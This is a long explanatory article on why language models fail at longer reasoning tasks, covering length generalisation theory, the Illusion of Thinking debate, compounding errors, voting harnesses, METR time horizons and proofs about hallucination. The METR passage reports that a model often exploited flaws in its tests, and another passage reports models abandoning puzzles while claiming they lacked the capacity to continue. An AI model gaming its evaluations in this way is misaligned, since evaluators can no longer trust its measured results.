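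Even in the cup problem, written reasoning can outgrow the context window. At five tokens per row, a list of a thousand swaps takes 5,000 tokens, which a current model can easily write. A million swaps take five million tokens, five times what fits into DeepSeek-V4's context window, and the model has to draw on a longer text for each new token. An ordinary computer program needs only enough memory for five letters to do the same job, because it overwrites the old row instead of keeping it.

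## Learning procedures that hold for longer problems

The theorems about written reasoning show that suitable weights exist, but training has to find them using examples that all fall below some length. Suppose a network learns addition only from numbers of up to three digits. The school method fits every example, but so does a faulty method that passes a carry along at most three times, so the training data provide no basis for preferring either one. Both methods get 1,000 for 999 + 1, but on 9,999 + 1 the faulty method drops the fourth carry and gets 0 instead of 10,000.

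Success on problems longer than any in training is called length generalisation. Written steps should help, because they can break an unfamiliar problem into familiar ones. Zhang and colleagues give the example of 7 × 26. A model that has learned only single-digit products, multiplication by ten and addition can write 7 × 2 = 14, 10 × 14 = 140, 7 × 6 = 42 and 140 + 42 = 182. But longer problems also need more steps, and at some point the chain of steps is longer than any in training. The model then has to keep track of where it is in the chain.

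### Multiplication and the zebra puzzle

The best-known early experiments come from *Faith and Fate* (2023), by Nouha Dziri of the Allen Institute for AI and colleagues. GPT-4 was right 59% of the time when multiplying two three-digit numbers and 4% of the time with two four-digit numbers. The team also tested it on a logic puzzle in which clues such as "The Englishman lives in the red house" determine who owns a zebra. According to Quanta Magazine, GPT-4 solved every version with two houses and two attributes per house, 10% of those with four of each, and none with five of each, as in the original puzzle.

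GPT-4 might have seen too few examples, so the team trained the older GPT-3 on 1.8 million multiplication problems. It then did very well on new problems of the sizes in its training data, which included three digits times three and two digits times four. But it scored 2% on four digits times three. This is strong evidence that GPT-3 had not learned the general method, since the new size was barely larger than the old ones.

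Models have improved only a little since then at answering without written reasoning. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that most models now solve over 90% of three-digit multiplication problems when they must answer at once, but frontier models still cannot solve five-digit ones.

The way a model receives numbers greatly affects how well it adds numbers longer than those it trained on. Tom Goldstein of the University of Maryland and colleagues attached information to each digit about its place in the number. Quanta Magazine reports that a transformer trained this way on 20-digit additions could add 100-digit numbers with 98% accuracy, compared with about 3% without the extra information. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026), models that read numbers as plain text often failed sharply just beyond the lengths they had trained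 on. Helping them line up the digits extended this range by varying amounts. The paper distinguishes knowing how digits line up from having a procedure that stays reliable as numbers grow.

Some much smaller systems do learn such a procedure. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) describes a network with 321 weights that trained on numbers of two to six bits and then multiplied correctly at every length tested, up to 4,096 bits. The network repeats one small rule, and the number of repetitions is proportional to the length of the numbers. In *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026), small controllers learned from recordings of a correct procedure, on numbers of at most three digits for addition and five for multiplication. Several then added 5,000-digit numbers and multiplied 1,000-digit ones, although success varied with the training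 schedule. Short examples can therefore be enough when a system's design allows little except the right procedure. A language model's design is much less restrictive, and the model has to learn many other things as well.

### An idealised learner

In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) asked which procedures a transformer that writes out its reasoning can learn from short examples and still apply correctly to long ones. Real training is too messy to prove theorems about, so they used an idealised learner from earlier work.

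For each length n, this learner is given every problem that fits into n tokens together with its correct written reasoning. It then picks a transformer that predicts the next token correctly throughout these texts, preferring simple ones. It can choose only transformers in which the effect of position depends on the distance between two tokens and disappears beyond some distance. The learner succeeds if, once n is large enough, the transformers it picks also predict the next token correctly in longer texts, such as those of length 2n or n².

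Researchers use C-RASP, a small programming language, to describe what such a learner can pick up. A C-RASP program can count the tokens so far that meet a condition. It can also add, subtract and compare these counts, and look at tokens a fixed distance back. Checking whether there have been more As than Bs takes one line. But the language has no instruction for going to the 417th token or for finding the most recent mention of something. Counting suits transformers because an attention head averages over positions, and an average works the same way for ten tokens as for ten thousand.

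If a C-RASP program can do a task, the idealised learner is guaranteed to generalise to longer cases of it. C-RASP has also been a fairly good predictor of how real transformers behave. In earlier experiments, they tended to generalise to longer inputs on tasks that C-RASP can express but not on other tasks.

### Parity, worked through

Parity illustrates how much the format of the reasoning matters. The input 1101 has three 1s, so the answer is "odd". The obvious way to write out the reasoning is to list the parity after each bit, with E for even and O for odd: O, E, E, O. To write the third letter, the model has to look at the third bit. How far back that bit is depends on the length of the input, so a rule that looks back a fixed distance fails when the length changes.

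The C-RASP program of Kraus and colleagues starts with E, since zero 1s is an even number, and then switches letter once for every 1 in the input, without ever looking for a particular bit.

| Letters written so far | Comparison with the number of 1s, which is 3 | Next token |
|---|---|---|
| (none) | Nothing written yet | E |
| E | 1 letter, not more than 3 | O |
| E O | 2 letters, not more than 3 | E |
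| E O E | 3 letters, not more than 3 | O |
| E O E O | 4 letters, one more than 3 | A separator |

After the separator, the program copies the letter just before it, which is O, and stops. Each step needs only two counts and the last one or two tokens, so the same program works for an input with three million 1s.

### Why writing more does not help this learner

Parity is in TC0, so a transformer can compute it without written reasoning, which matters more for problems that are probably outside TC0, such as the five cups. Kraus and colleagues proved that this advantage disappears under the stricter requirement. With a finite vocabulary, any yes-or-no problem that a C-RASP program can solve with written reasoning is in TC0, however long the reasoning is.

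The proof involves two imaginary people, Alice, who has the input, and Bob, who has to write the chain of reasoning without seeing it. A C-RASP program uses the input only through a fixed number of counts, taken at the last few positions. Once Alice sends Bob those counts, he can write the entire chain alone. If the input has N tokens, each count is at most N, so k counts allow at most (N + 1)ᵏ different messages. For 1,000 tokens and three counts, that is about a billion.

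A circuit can now replace Bob. It computes the counts with majority gates and looks up the answer in a table with one entry for each possible message. The table is enormous, but its size is polynomial and the lookup has constant depth, so the whole circuit is in TC0. Bob never learns more about the input than Alice's first message contained, however much he writes. In the cup problem, for example, the counts don't give him the full order of the swaps.

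If a problem is outside TC0, the idealised learner therefore keeps failing at some longer test length, however long its training examples become. Kraus and colleagues expect the same failure with the position schemes common in current models. The theorems about what transformers can represent still hold, but the idealised learner can't be relied on to find the weights they describe.

TC0 is also only an upper limit. A circuit can easily copy a long string that contains repetitions, but earlier work by Jiang and colleagues implies that no C-RASP program can do this for strings of every length, even with written reasoning.

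### Signposts and recorded changes

The solution is a vocabulary that grows with the size of the problem. To simulate a Turing machine, a model has to find the entries for a particular tape cell in a long text and work out which one is the latest.

For the first task, Kraus and colleagues put a unique label, which they call a signpost, next to each cell's contents. The network only has to check whether two labels match. During training, the labels start from a random number, so short examples also contain high labels.

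For the second task, the model records changes of value. Suppose a cell starts at 0 and the text later gives its value as 1, then 0, then 1. The current value is the last entry, which C-RASP cannot find. If the text instead records "0 to 1", "1 to 0" and "0 to 1", counting is enough. The value 1 has two changes in and one out, so its balance is 1. The value 0 has 1 for being the starting value, plus one change in, minus two changes out, so its balance is 0. The current value is always the one with a balance of 1.

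With both devices, an extended version of C-RASP can imitate any Turing machine, using four tokens for each step of a machine with one tape. The idealised learner then generalises to longer cases of any problem a computer can solve. No real vocabulary is infinite, but a model with a fixed context window needs only half as many labels as the window has tokens. A million-token window would need 500,000 labels, about ten times GPT-2's vocabulary.

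### What happened in real training

Kraus and colleagues then trained small GPT-2-style transformers, with six layers and 25 million weights, on parity, nested true-or-false formulas, and a version of the cup problem with five objects. The training problems went up to length 30 and the test problems up to 60.

On parity, the format that records only changes worked well up to twice the training length, while the obvious format failed. Signposts made results on the formulas much better. On the five objects, the model generalised to 1.7 times the training length, or about 51 swaps, with signposts alone, and further when it also recorded changes. But when the training problems went up to length 50, only one run on the five objects generalised. The researchers suspect those models needed more training, although each had already seen seven million examples.

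These results are modest compared with a guarantee for every length. They come from the best three of seven random starts for each format, chosen with a validation set that included problems longer than those in training. They show that ordinary training can find a procedure that works on longer problems, but not that it usually does.

The same ideas helped existing models without retraining. The team gave three open models, with 7, 24 and 70 billion weights, five worked examples and then problems of length 10 to 30. Using ordinary numbers as signposts generally improved accuracy, and the gain grew with length. In another test, the models had to state the final values of variables in a short program without writing out their reasoning. They did much better when comments gave each variable's old and new value. This test is slightly generous because whoever writes the comments has already looked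 up the old values.

It is unclear how far the theorem applies to frontier models. Developers train them by gradually adjusting them on a huge mixture of texts, and nobody has shown that this process behaves like the idealised learner. The models' vocabularies are finite, but they can write numbers of any size, and they might have learned to use labels from the many numbered lists, tables and programs they have seen. The failure the theorem predicts may also begin only at lengths that no context window can hold. The theorem gives a plausible reason why written reasoning so often breaks down on longer problems, but nobody can use it to predict the length at which a particular model will fail.

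### The Illusion of Thinking

The most widely discussed test of that breaking point came from Apple in June 2025. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave reasoning models four puzzles that they could make harder one step at a time:

- **Tower of Hanoi:** move a stack of N disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves.
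- **Checker Jumping:** swap N red and N blue checkers on a single row, which takes at least (N + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing:** ferry N actors and their agents across a river in a small boat, without leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there.
- **Blocks World:** rearrange stacks of blocks.

The tests covered Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, among other models, mostly with 25 attempts at each puzzle size. On easy puzzles, models that did not reason at length did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium puzzles. Beyond a certain size, which varied by model and puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero for both kinds of model. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Supplying the solution method in the prompt made no meaningful difference.

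The reply that drew the most attention was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), which Lawsen credits mostly to the language model Claude Opus. It made three main objections.

One objection was that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three people, so the test had penalized models for not solving impossible puzzles. This was correct. The Apple team dropped those cases in a revised version of *The Illusion of Thinking* and pointed out that most models failed even with three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 moves.

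Another objection was that the answers were too long for the models' output limits. An early draft estimated that the largest Tower of Hanoi solution that would fit had six or seven disks, close to where the models had failed. But it wrongly assumed that models wrote out the full list of moves again at every step. The corrected estimate is that about 12 disks fit within a limit of 64,000 tokens, but the collapse began at seven or eight. The Apple team removed the sizes above 12. They also reported that, with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. Lawsen then argued that models were choosing to stop early, and quoted one that broke off "to avoid making this too long".

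In *Lost in Context* (2026), Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues later measured how often this happens. They gave six models Tower of Hanoi puzzles with up to 12 disks, and a panel of language models sorted the failures into wrong answers and cases where the model abandoned the task, claiming it lacked the capacity. Giving up accounted for 73% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures and 66% of DeepSeek-R1's. Lawsen was therefore largely right about the two models that Apple had studied most closely, although some of those attempts might have failed even if the model had continued. Newer models mostly gave wrong answers instead, and giving up accounted for only 11% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's failures and 5% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Extra training on examples of not giving up cut the behaviour by more than half, so at least part of the 2025 collapse came from behaviour that training could change.

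Finally, Lawsen objected that models could solve the puzzle in another form. When asked to write a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models nearly always succeeded, so they clearly knew the method, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. But this does not refute Apple's more interesting finding that the models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out a method they knew, even on puzzles well within their output limits.

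### Newer models on the same puzzles

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, extended the test to nine puzzles, including Sudoku and Rubik's Cube, and to newer models such as GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. They still found steep drops beyond a certain size. They take such drops as a sign that models rely on rough patterns, because the accuracy of a true procedure should fall gradually. But by their own formula, a steady procedure with rare slips also produces a steep drop. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time will complete a seven-disk tower in 88% of attempts, a ten-disk tower in 36% and a twelve-disk tower in under 2%.

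Looking at individual moves is more informative. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the winning strategy, allowed no tools, and prompted them for one move at a time, showing only the current position. In Checker Jumping, the models got most moves right almost every time, but they got a few wrong more than half the time, as GPT-5.2 did with 15 checkers a side. Voting among repeated answers did not help there, because the model kept making the same mistake. With voting, GPT-5.2 never finished the puzzle at 15 checkers a side but finished 96% of the time at 16. Different models made errors on different positions.

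This pattern, which random errors would not produce, suggests that GPT-5.2 applied the rule correctly in most positions and did something else in a few, much like the network that learned to carry only three times. The models ran at low reasoning effort, so more reasoning might have removed some of these errors.

Pushkin and Abbé got around the bad positions by having the model plan eight moves ahead from overlapping starting points. GPT-5.2 then solved every puzzle with up to 16 checkers a side, and 80% of those with 17, which take 323 moves. In Apple's test, models had broken down at around four a side, or 24 moves. Part of this improvement came from the harness, which divided up the work and compared the answers.

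Tower of Hanoi has proved easier. Pushkin and Abbé found that o4-mini's errors were spread evenly over the moves and rare enough for voting to correct, and *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used a similar method on a 20-disk tower. Even without a harness, GPT-5-mini solved 73% of a range of towers in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025).

The breakdown therefore happens on longer problems than it used to, but it still happened in models up to GPT-5.2. The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than these and may well get further.

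### Handing the procedure to a program

The Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks has 32,767 moves, or roughly 330,000 tokens by Lawsen's estimate of ten per move. The models' programs took fewer than 5,000 tokens. A program for 20 disks is no longer than one for five, because an ordinary computer carries out the repeated steps when it runs the program. The model can also test its program on three disks first.

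Code removes the limit for the combined system without improving the network, because another machine runs the procedure, as the calculator does in the multiplication example.

The Apple team had excluded tools for this reason. *The Illusion of Thinking* compares a model that runs code to a student who uses software in an integration exam. Programs for these puzzles are also probably in the training data, so a model that writes one may only be recalling it. Both points are fair if the aim is to measure what the network can do by itself, but they matter less to someone who wants the answer. The concern about recall would no longer apply if a model wrote a correct program for a puzzle with newly invented rules, and the Apple team agree that tools become a worthwhile test when no known program exists.

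A model can also keep control of a procedure and hand over only parts of it. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) had a model work through MD5, a standard calculation that turns a file into a short fingerprint, in a transcript of 196 dependent steps. A single wrong bit spoils the result. The paper presents this as evidence against the view that errors must build up over such a chain, but the exact arithmetic required repeated answers to each basic operation.

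Code helps least when nobody can write the steps down in advance. Suppose a model has to read 300 emails from a negotiation and keep track of what each side has agreed to. A program can store the list of terms and make sure that no email is skipped. But deciding whether an email accepts an offer or merely acknowledges it requires understanding language, so the model still has to make that judgment itself for each of the 300 emails.

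## Errors that accumulate over long tasks

If the model judges each of those 300 emails correctly 99% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will get through the whole negotiation without a mistake in only about 5% of attempts. Yann LeCun generalises this calculation in his argument about how errors build up over long outputs. The argument applies even to a model that has learned the right procedure but occasionally slips.

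LeCun made the argument in slides for a philosophical debate and in posts that the Japanese notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces. He pictures the correct answers to a question as a tree, which branches wherever two of them diverge. Suppose each new token has a probability e of leaving the tree, and an answer that has left it never gets back. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

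(1 − e)ⁿ

If the error rate per step, e, is 1%, a hundred-step task succeeds 37% of the time, and a thousand-step task succeeds about 4 times in 100,000. LeCun grants that training can lower e, but he argues that it cannot bring e to zero, and that a real solution would therefore need a model that doesn't produce text one token at a time. He still called models that do so "doomed" at a New York University seminar in September 2025, according to the marketing news site PPC Land.

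Under this formula, the chance of success falls to one half after about 0.69/e steps, which is 69 steps at an error rate of 1% and 693 steps at 0.1%. Halving the error rate therefore roughly doubles the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, but it never makes that length unlimited.

### What the formula assumes

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and asks whether real systems meet its assumptions. The formula assumes that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent and never repaired, and that a text that leaves the set of correct answers cannot return to it.

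The error rate varies from token to token. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) gives the example of "Mark Zuckerberg is the CEO of", which a model completes with almost no risk of error. An answer of a thousand tokens might contain only 20 points at which the model could plausibly go wrong. If the model had a 99% chance of getting each one right, the whole answer would be right 82% of the time. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because longer tasks usually contain more of these difficult points.

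Sawtell-Rickson reports that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. An extreme example shows how much the assumption matters. A model might understand a task in 99% of attempts and then make no mistakes, but misunderstand it in the other 1% and get every step wrong. Its average error rate would be 1% per step, yet it would complete a thousand steps without error 99% of the time.

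The assumption that errors are never repaired is the one that fails most clearly for models that check their own work. A model might write "17 × 6 = 92", notice the mistake, and continue with "no, 102". By LeCun's definition, the text left the tree of correct answers for good at "92", but the final answer can still be right if the model catches the mistake in its written reasoning before it answers.

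Training affects how often a model recovers from its own mistakes. If it only learns to imitate finished texts, it is trained on few examples of anyone correcting the kinds of mistakes it makes. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts, including those with mistakes, and these attempts score better when it recovers from its mistakes.

When a model corrects some of its errors, its success rate still falls exponentially with task length, but much more slowly. If a model makes errors on 1% of steps but corrects nine in ten of them, its uncorrected error rate is 0.1%, and it completes a thousand steps successfully 37% of the time. If it corrects 99 in 100, it succeeds 90% of the time. A reliable checker, such as those used for mathematical proofs, can stop the decline altogether because it lets no error through. Without one, a model that has misunderstood the task will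 probably miss its own mistake.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, studied how many steps of a simple plan language models can carry out correctly. They supplied the plan and the information it required, so the models only had to look up numbers in a dictionary and keep a running total. Larger models stayed correct for many more steps than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones were almost perfect on a single step.

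The title refers to the arithmetic above. The length of task a model can complete can grow quickly even when its scores on short tests improve slowly. For example, raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% per step looks negligible on a test of short questions, but it lets a model complete tasks ten times as long.

In the same experiments, accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because the models' earlier mistakes were still in the context window. When the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier steps, the models made more errors on the next step. This happened with larger models too, but models that reasoned in writing before each answer largely avoided it.

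The network's only input is the text so far, as *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* points out, and that text includes its earlier mistakes. Text full of errors resembles the work of someone careless, and a network trained to continue texts may continue it in the same careless way.

This effect matters for tasks that allow recovery, because it makes a model less reliable just when it needs to correct a mistake. It does not lower the chance of a flawless run, because it begins only after the first mistake. One remedy is to keep earlier mistakes out of the context window.

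### Repair by voting

Researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin combined this remedy with voting in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their harness splits a task into the smallest possible steps. For each step, it asks the model the same question in separate conversations until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. It then passes the winning result to the next step and discards the rest.

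Suppose the model gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong one. This is the worst case, because wrong answers that differ from one another split their votes. The probability that the right answer wins is

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

The reason is that every sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead has a mirror image, with right and wrong votes swapped, that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. If each vote is right with probability p, the original sequence is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as probable as its mirror image, because it contains k more right votes than wrong ones. This ratio is the same for every such pair, so it also gives the odds that the right answer wins. When p is 99%, raising k by one multiplies those odds by 99.

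The probability of completing s steps is the step reliability raised to the power s. The table continues the example of 99% per sample.

| Lead required | Chance that a step goes wrong | Average samples per step | Chance that a million steps are all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 | Practically zero |
| 2 | About 1 in 9,800 | 2.0 | Practically zero |
| 3 | About 1 in 970,000 | 3.1 | 36% |
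| 4 | About 1 in 96 million | 4.1 | 99% |

If a task is 99 times as long, the winning answer at each step needs to lead by only about one more vote. The required lead therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, s, and the total computation grows roughly as s log s. With a fixed lead, the chance of finishing without an error still falls exponentially with the number of steps, but the error rate at each step falls exponentially as the lead increases, and each vote takes little computation.

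Small steps are essential. If each sample covered a thousand steps at 99% accuracy per step, only about 4 samples in 100,000 would be entirely correct, so the harness would need about 23,000 samples on average to get one correct vote.

The researchers tested the method on a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that does not reason at length. In each call, the model received the winning strategy, the position of the disks and the previous move, and had to return the next move and the resulting position. With short answers the model was wrong only about once in a thousand samples, so a lead of three was enough for the system to make every move correctly.

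The harness also discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Long answers were rare, but around 10% of them were wrong, apparently because the model's reasoning had become muddled. Discarding them hardly changed the average error rate, and mainly helped by reducing the number of steps on which the first two samples were both wrong, which happened more often than chance would explain.

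Such shared errors are the method's main weakness. If the model gets a particular step right only 40% of the time and always makes the same mistake otherwise, requiring a lead of four votes lowers its chance of getting that step right to 16%. One such step among a million would limit the whole run's chance of success to 16%. The Tower of Hanoi run had no step that bad, although one took 18 rounds of voting. Other puzzles do have such steps, as GPT-5.2 showed when it kept repeating the same wrong move in some Checker Jumping positions. Rewording the question between samples, or asking different models, might make the same mistake less likely to recur.

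The method also requires a task that can be divided into small steps. A Tower of Hanoi position can be fully described in one line, and the researchers supplied the strategy. In a large software project, an early choice affects hundreds of later ones. The voting in this run also required answers to match word for word, which two good software designs will not do. The team got promising early results on long multiplication by having models divide the problem themselves, but left open which important tasks can't be divided this way.

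### How long a task models can complete

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, measures performance on tasks that are hard to split into independent parts. Its typical long task resembles debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem. METR would not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, since many people could solve them in parallel.

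METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures time horizons. METR pays skilled professionals to do each task and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. It then usually gives a model six attempts at each task, with a harness that supplies tools, and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%, and the 80% horizon is defined likewise. Both horizons measure task difficulty, and the model is usually several times faster than the person.

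*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the 50% horizon rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a 50% horizon of around 16 hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam) reports that the model's 80% horizon was only 4 hours.

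The highest of these figures are very uncertain. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. The figures also depend on the choice of curve. In March, METR (2026) calculated that other reasonable curves would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

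The human completion times add further uncertainty. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that horizons rise by 28 to 47% when the analysis includes people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any single horizon estimate.

Cheating can also make a result almost meaningless. In June, METR declined to endorse any figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model exploited flaws in the tests so often. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success.

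The tasks are tidier than most work. They come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them automatically. Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph* that METR itself admits very few of them penalise mistakes. This matters particularly for LeCun's argument, because a model can correct errors more easily when it can run its code, read the error message and try again. By contrast, someone who sends a payment to the wrong account may not get a second attempt.

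Naam calculates from data published by OpenAI and Google that their models succeed 80% of the time on internal tasks of about 16 and 9 minutes, respectively. Extrapolations from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times higher. Part of the gap may arise because specialists can do a task up to ten times faster than the professionals METR hires, who come to it without background. Even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four, which may reflect messier tasks at the companies. The numbers are rough, partly because Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for unclear or unsolvable requests and faulty tools.

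METR has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to its tests, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities needed for AI research were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

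### Does success fall exponentially?

If every hour of human work carried the same risk of a fatal error, the 80% horizon would be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. A 50% horizon of 16 hours would then imply an 80% horizon of about 5 hours, close to the 4 hours reported for Claude Mythos Preview. This rough match seems at first to support LeCun.

METR's curve instead gives the chance of success on a task of t hours as 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵝ), where h is the 50% horizon and β sets the steepness. If the 50% horizon is 16 hours and the 80% horizon is 4 hours, β equals 1. The two formulas give nearly the same results for short tasks but very different results for long ones.

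| Human time | Success with a constant error rate | Success on METR's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 96% | 94% |
| 4 hours | 84% | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 64 hours | 6% | 20% |
| 160 hours (about a month of work) | 0.1% | 9% |

The task suite behind these horizons cannot decide between them, because none of its tasks took people more than 30 hours.

Fithian's (2026) reanalysis of METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also counts against a constant error rate. Fithian found that task difficulty barely rises as the time a human needs goes from 2 to 30 minutes, but rises steadily outside that range. If errors came at a constant rate per minute, a model would be much more likely to fail a 30-minute task than a 2-minute one.

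In repeated attempts at tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, near its 50% horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, six attempts would all succeed on only one task in 64 and all fail on one in 64. Most of GPT-5's failures therefore depended on the task, which suggests a missing skill or a repeated misunderstanding rather than random slips. Voting among attempts would do little for the tasks it always failed, but better training might help.

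### Whether the argument sets a ceiling

LeCun's formula would limit task length if the error rate e could not fall below some fixed value and nothing could repair the remaining errors. His argument supports neither assumption. From GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview, the 50% horizon grew about 240-fold in roughly three years. If errors occur at a constant rate within a task, that rate must have fallen by the same factor. Voting can make the remaining errors as rare as needed, provided the steps are small and the errors are not shared between votes. LeCun is right that a language model always has some chance of going wrong, but this sets no fixed limit on the length of task it can complete.

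The argument is more useful as a warning about reliability. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and doesn't measure dependability. With a constant error rate, a model that completes half of all 16-hour tasks would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about 14 minutes. METR doesn't publish the task length at which models succeed 99% of the time, because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short. It expects a similar trend at higher reliability, which would mean that models will eventually do long tasks dependably, but later than they reach 50% success on them.

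Marcus also attributes much of the recent progress to code interpreters, checking and harnesses rather than to larger models. He may well be right, but these additions would let the system correct its errors, so his point is a further reason to doubt that there is a fixed limit on what models and tools can achieve together.

Errors are hardest to repair when a task has no single right answer to vote for. METR's November tests included designing new evaluations of AI models, and its staff judged none of the models' designs useful. Voting selects the answer a model gives most often, so it could not have found a useful design among them.

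## Proofs that false statements cannot be eliminated

Voting and checking can make errors rare, but several papers claim to prove that nothing can completely eliminate hallucinations, which are false statements that sound plausible. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

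The proofs draw on logic, statistics and the limits of storage. None of them depends on the transformer, and they are much weaker if a model is allowed to say "I don't know".

### Diagonalisation

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) adapt Georg Cantor's method for showing that some infinite sets are larger than others. They treat a language model as a program that takes any text and always finishes with an answer. They assume that every question has exactly one correct answer, and count any other answer as a hallucination.

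All real language models belong to a set of programs that one could, in principle, put in a numbered list. One can also number all possible questions. The table shows the start of an invented example.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 2 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 3 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Correct answer | no | yes | no |

To get the bottom row, Xu and colleagues reverse each bold answer on the diagonal. Every model on the list is then wrong about at least one question. The list includes each model at every stage of its training, so more training does not help. If the questions allow many possible answers, one can also choose the correct answer to question 100 to differ from the answers of the first 100 models, and do the same for every other question. Each model is then wrong about infinitely many questions.

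The proof is valid, but it shows less than the paper's title suggests. In the table, the correct answer to question 1 is "no" only because model 1 answers "yes". Real facts don't depend on a model's answers. The proof therefore shows that no program can be right in every conceivable world, but not how often a particular program is wrong in ours. Xu and colleagues argue that the result applies to the real world because their formal world is part of it, but a world constructed to contradict a model need not resemble the real one.

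There are real questions that no program can always answer correctly. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer et al., 2025) uses the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given computer program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in all cases. A model that always answers yes or no must therefore be wrong in infinitely many cases. If it were wrong in only 50, a program could store the correct answers to those 50 in a table and use the model for everything else, which would do what Turing proved impossible.

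*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves a slightly stronger version of the theorem by Xu and colleagues. However, as its title suggests, infinitely many errors can still be extremely rare. For example, a model that was wrong only on prompts of more than a billion words would be wrong on infinitely many prompts, but no user would notice.

The definition of a hallucination is also very strict, because it includes any answer that differs from the correct one, even "I don't know". *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) illustrates the diagonal argument with a request for a grammatical sentence that the model cannot generate, and treats a refusal as a failure. No person could meet the equivalent request either, and the sensible reply is to say that it is impossible. Xu and colleagues do acknowledge that a model that never answers never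 hallucinates.

Diagonalisation applies to anything a computer can run, including recurrent networks, search engines and groups of models that check each other's output. It would also apply to people if a computer could simulate a human brain. Diagonalisation therefore gives no reason to expect replacing the transformer to help.

### Facts that appear only once

The statistical argument is more informative because it predicts how often a model will be wrong. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) consider arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays, for example, whereas a model can learn the rules of arithmetic and apply them to new numbers.

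Their result builds on an estimate that also goes back to Turing. Suppose that a fifth of the birthday statements in a collection of texts are the only mention of that person's birthday. If someone removes one statement at random, there is a one in five chance that the birthday no longer appears in the collection. A new statement from the same kind of source is about as likely to concern a person whose birthday is missing from the collection. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate its training text, so the model will state birthdays for such people about as often as new text from that source would, but it can only guess the dates.

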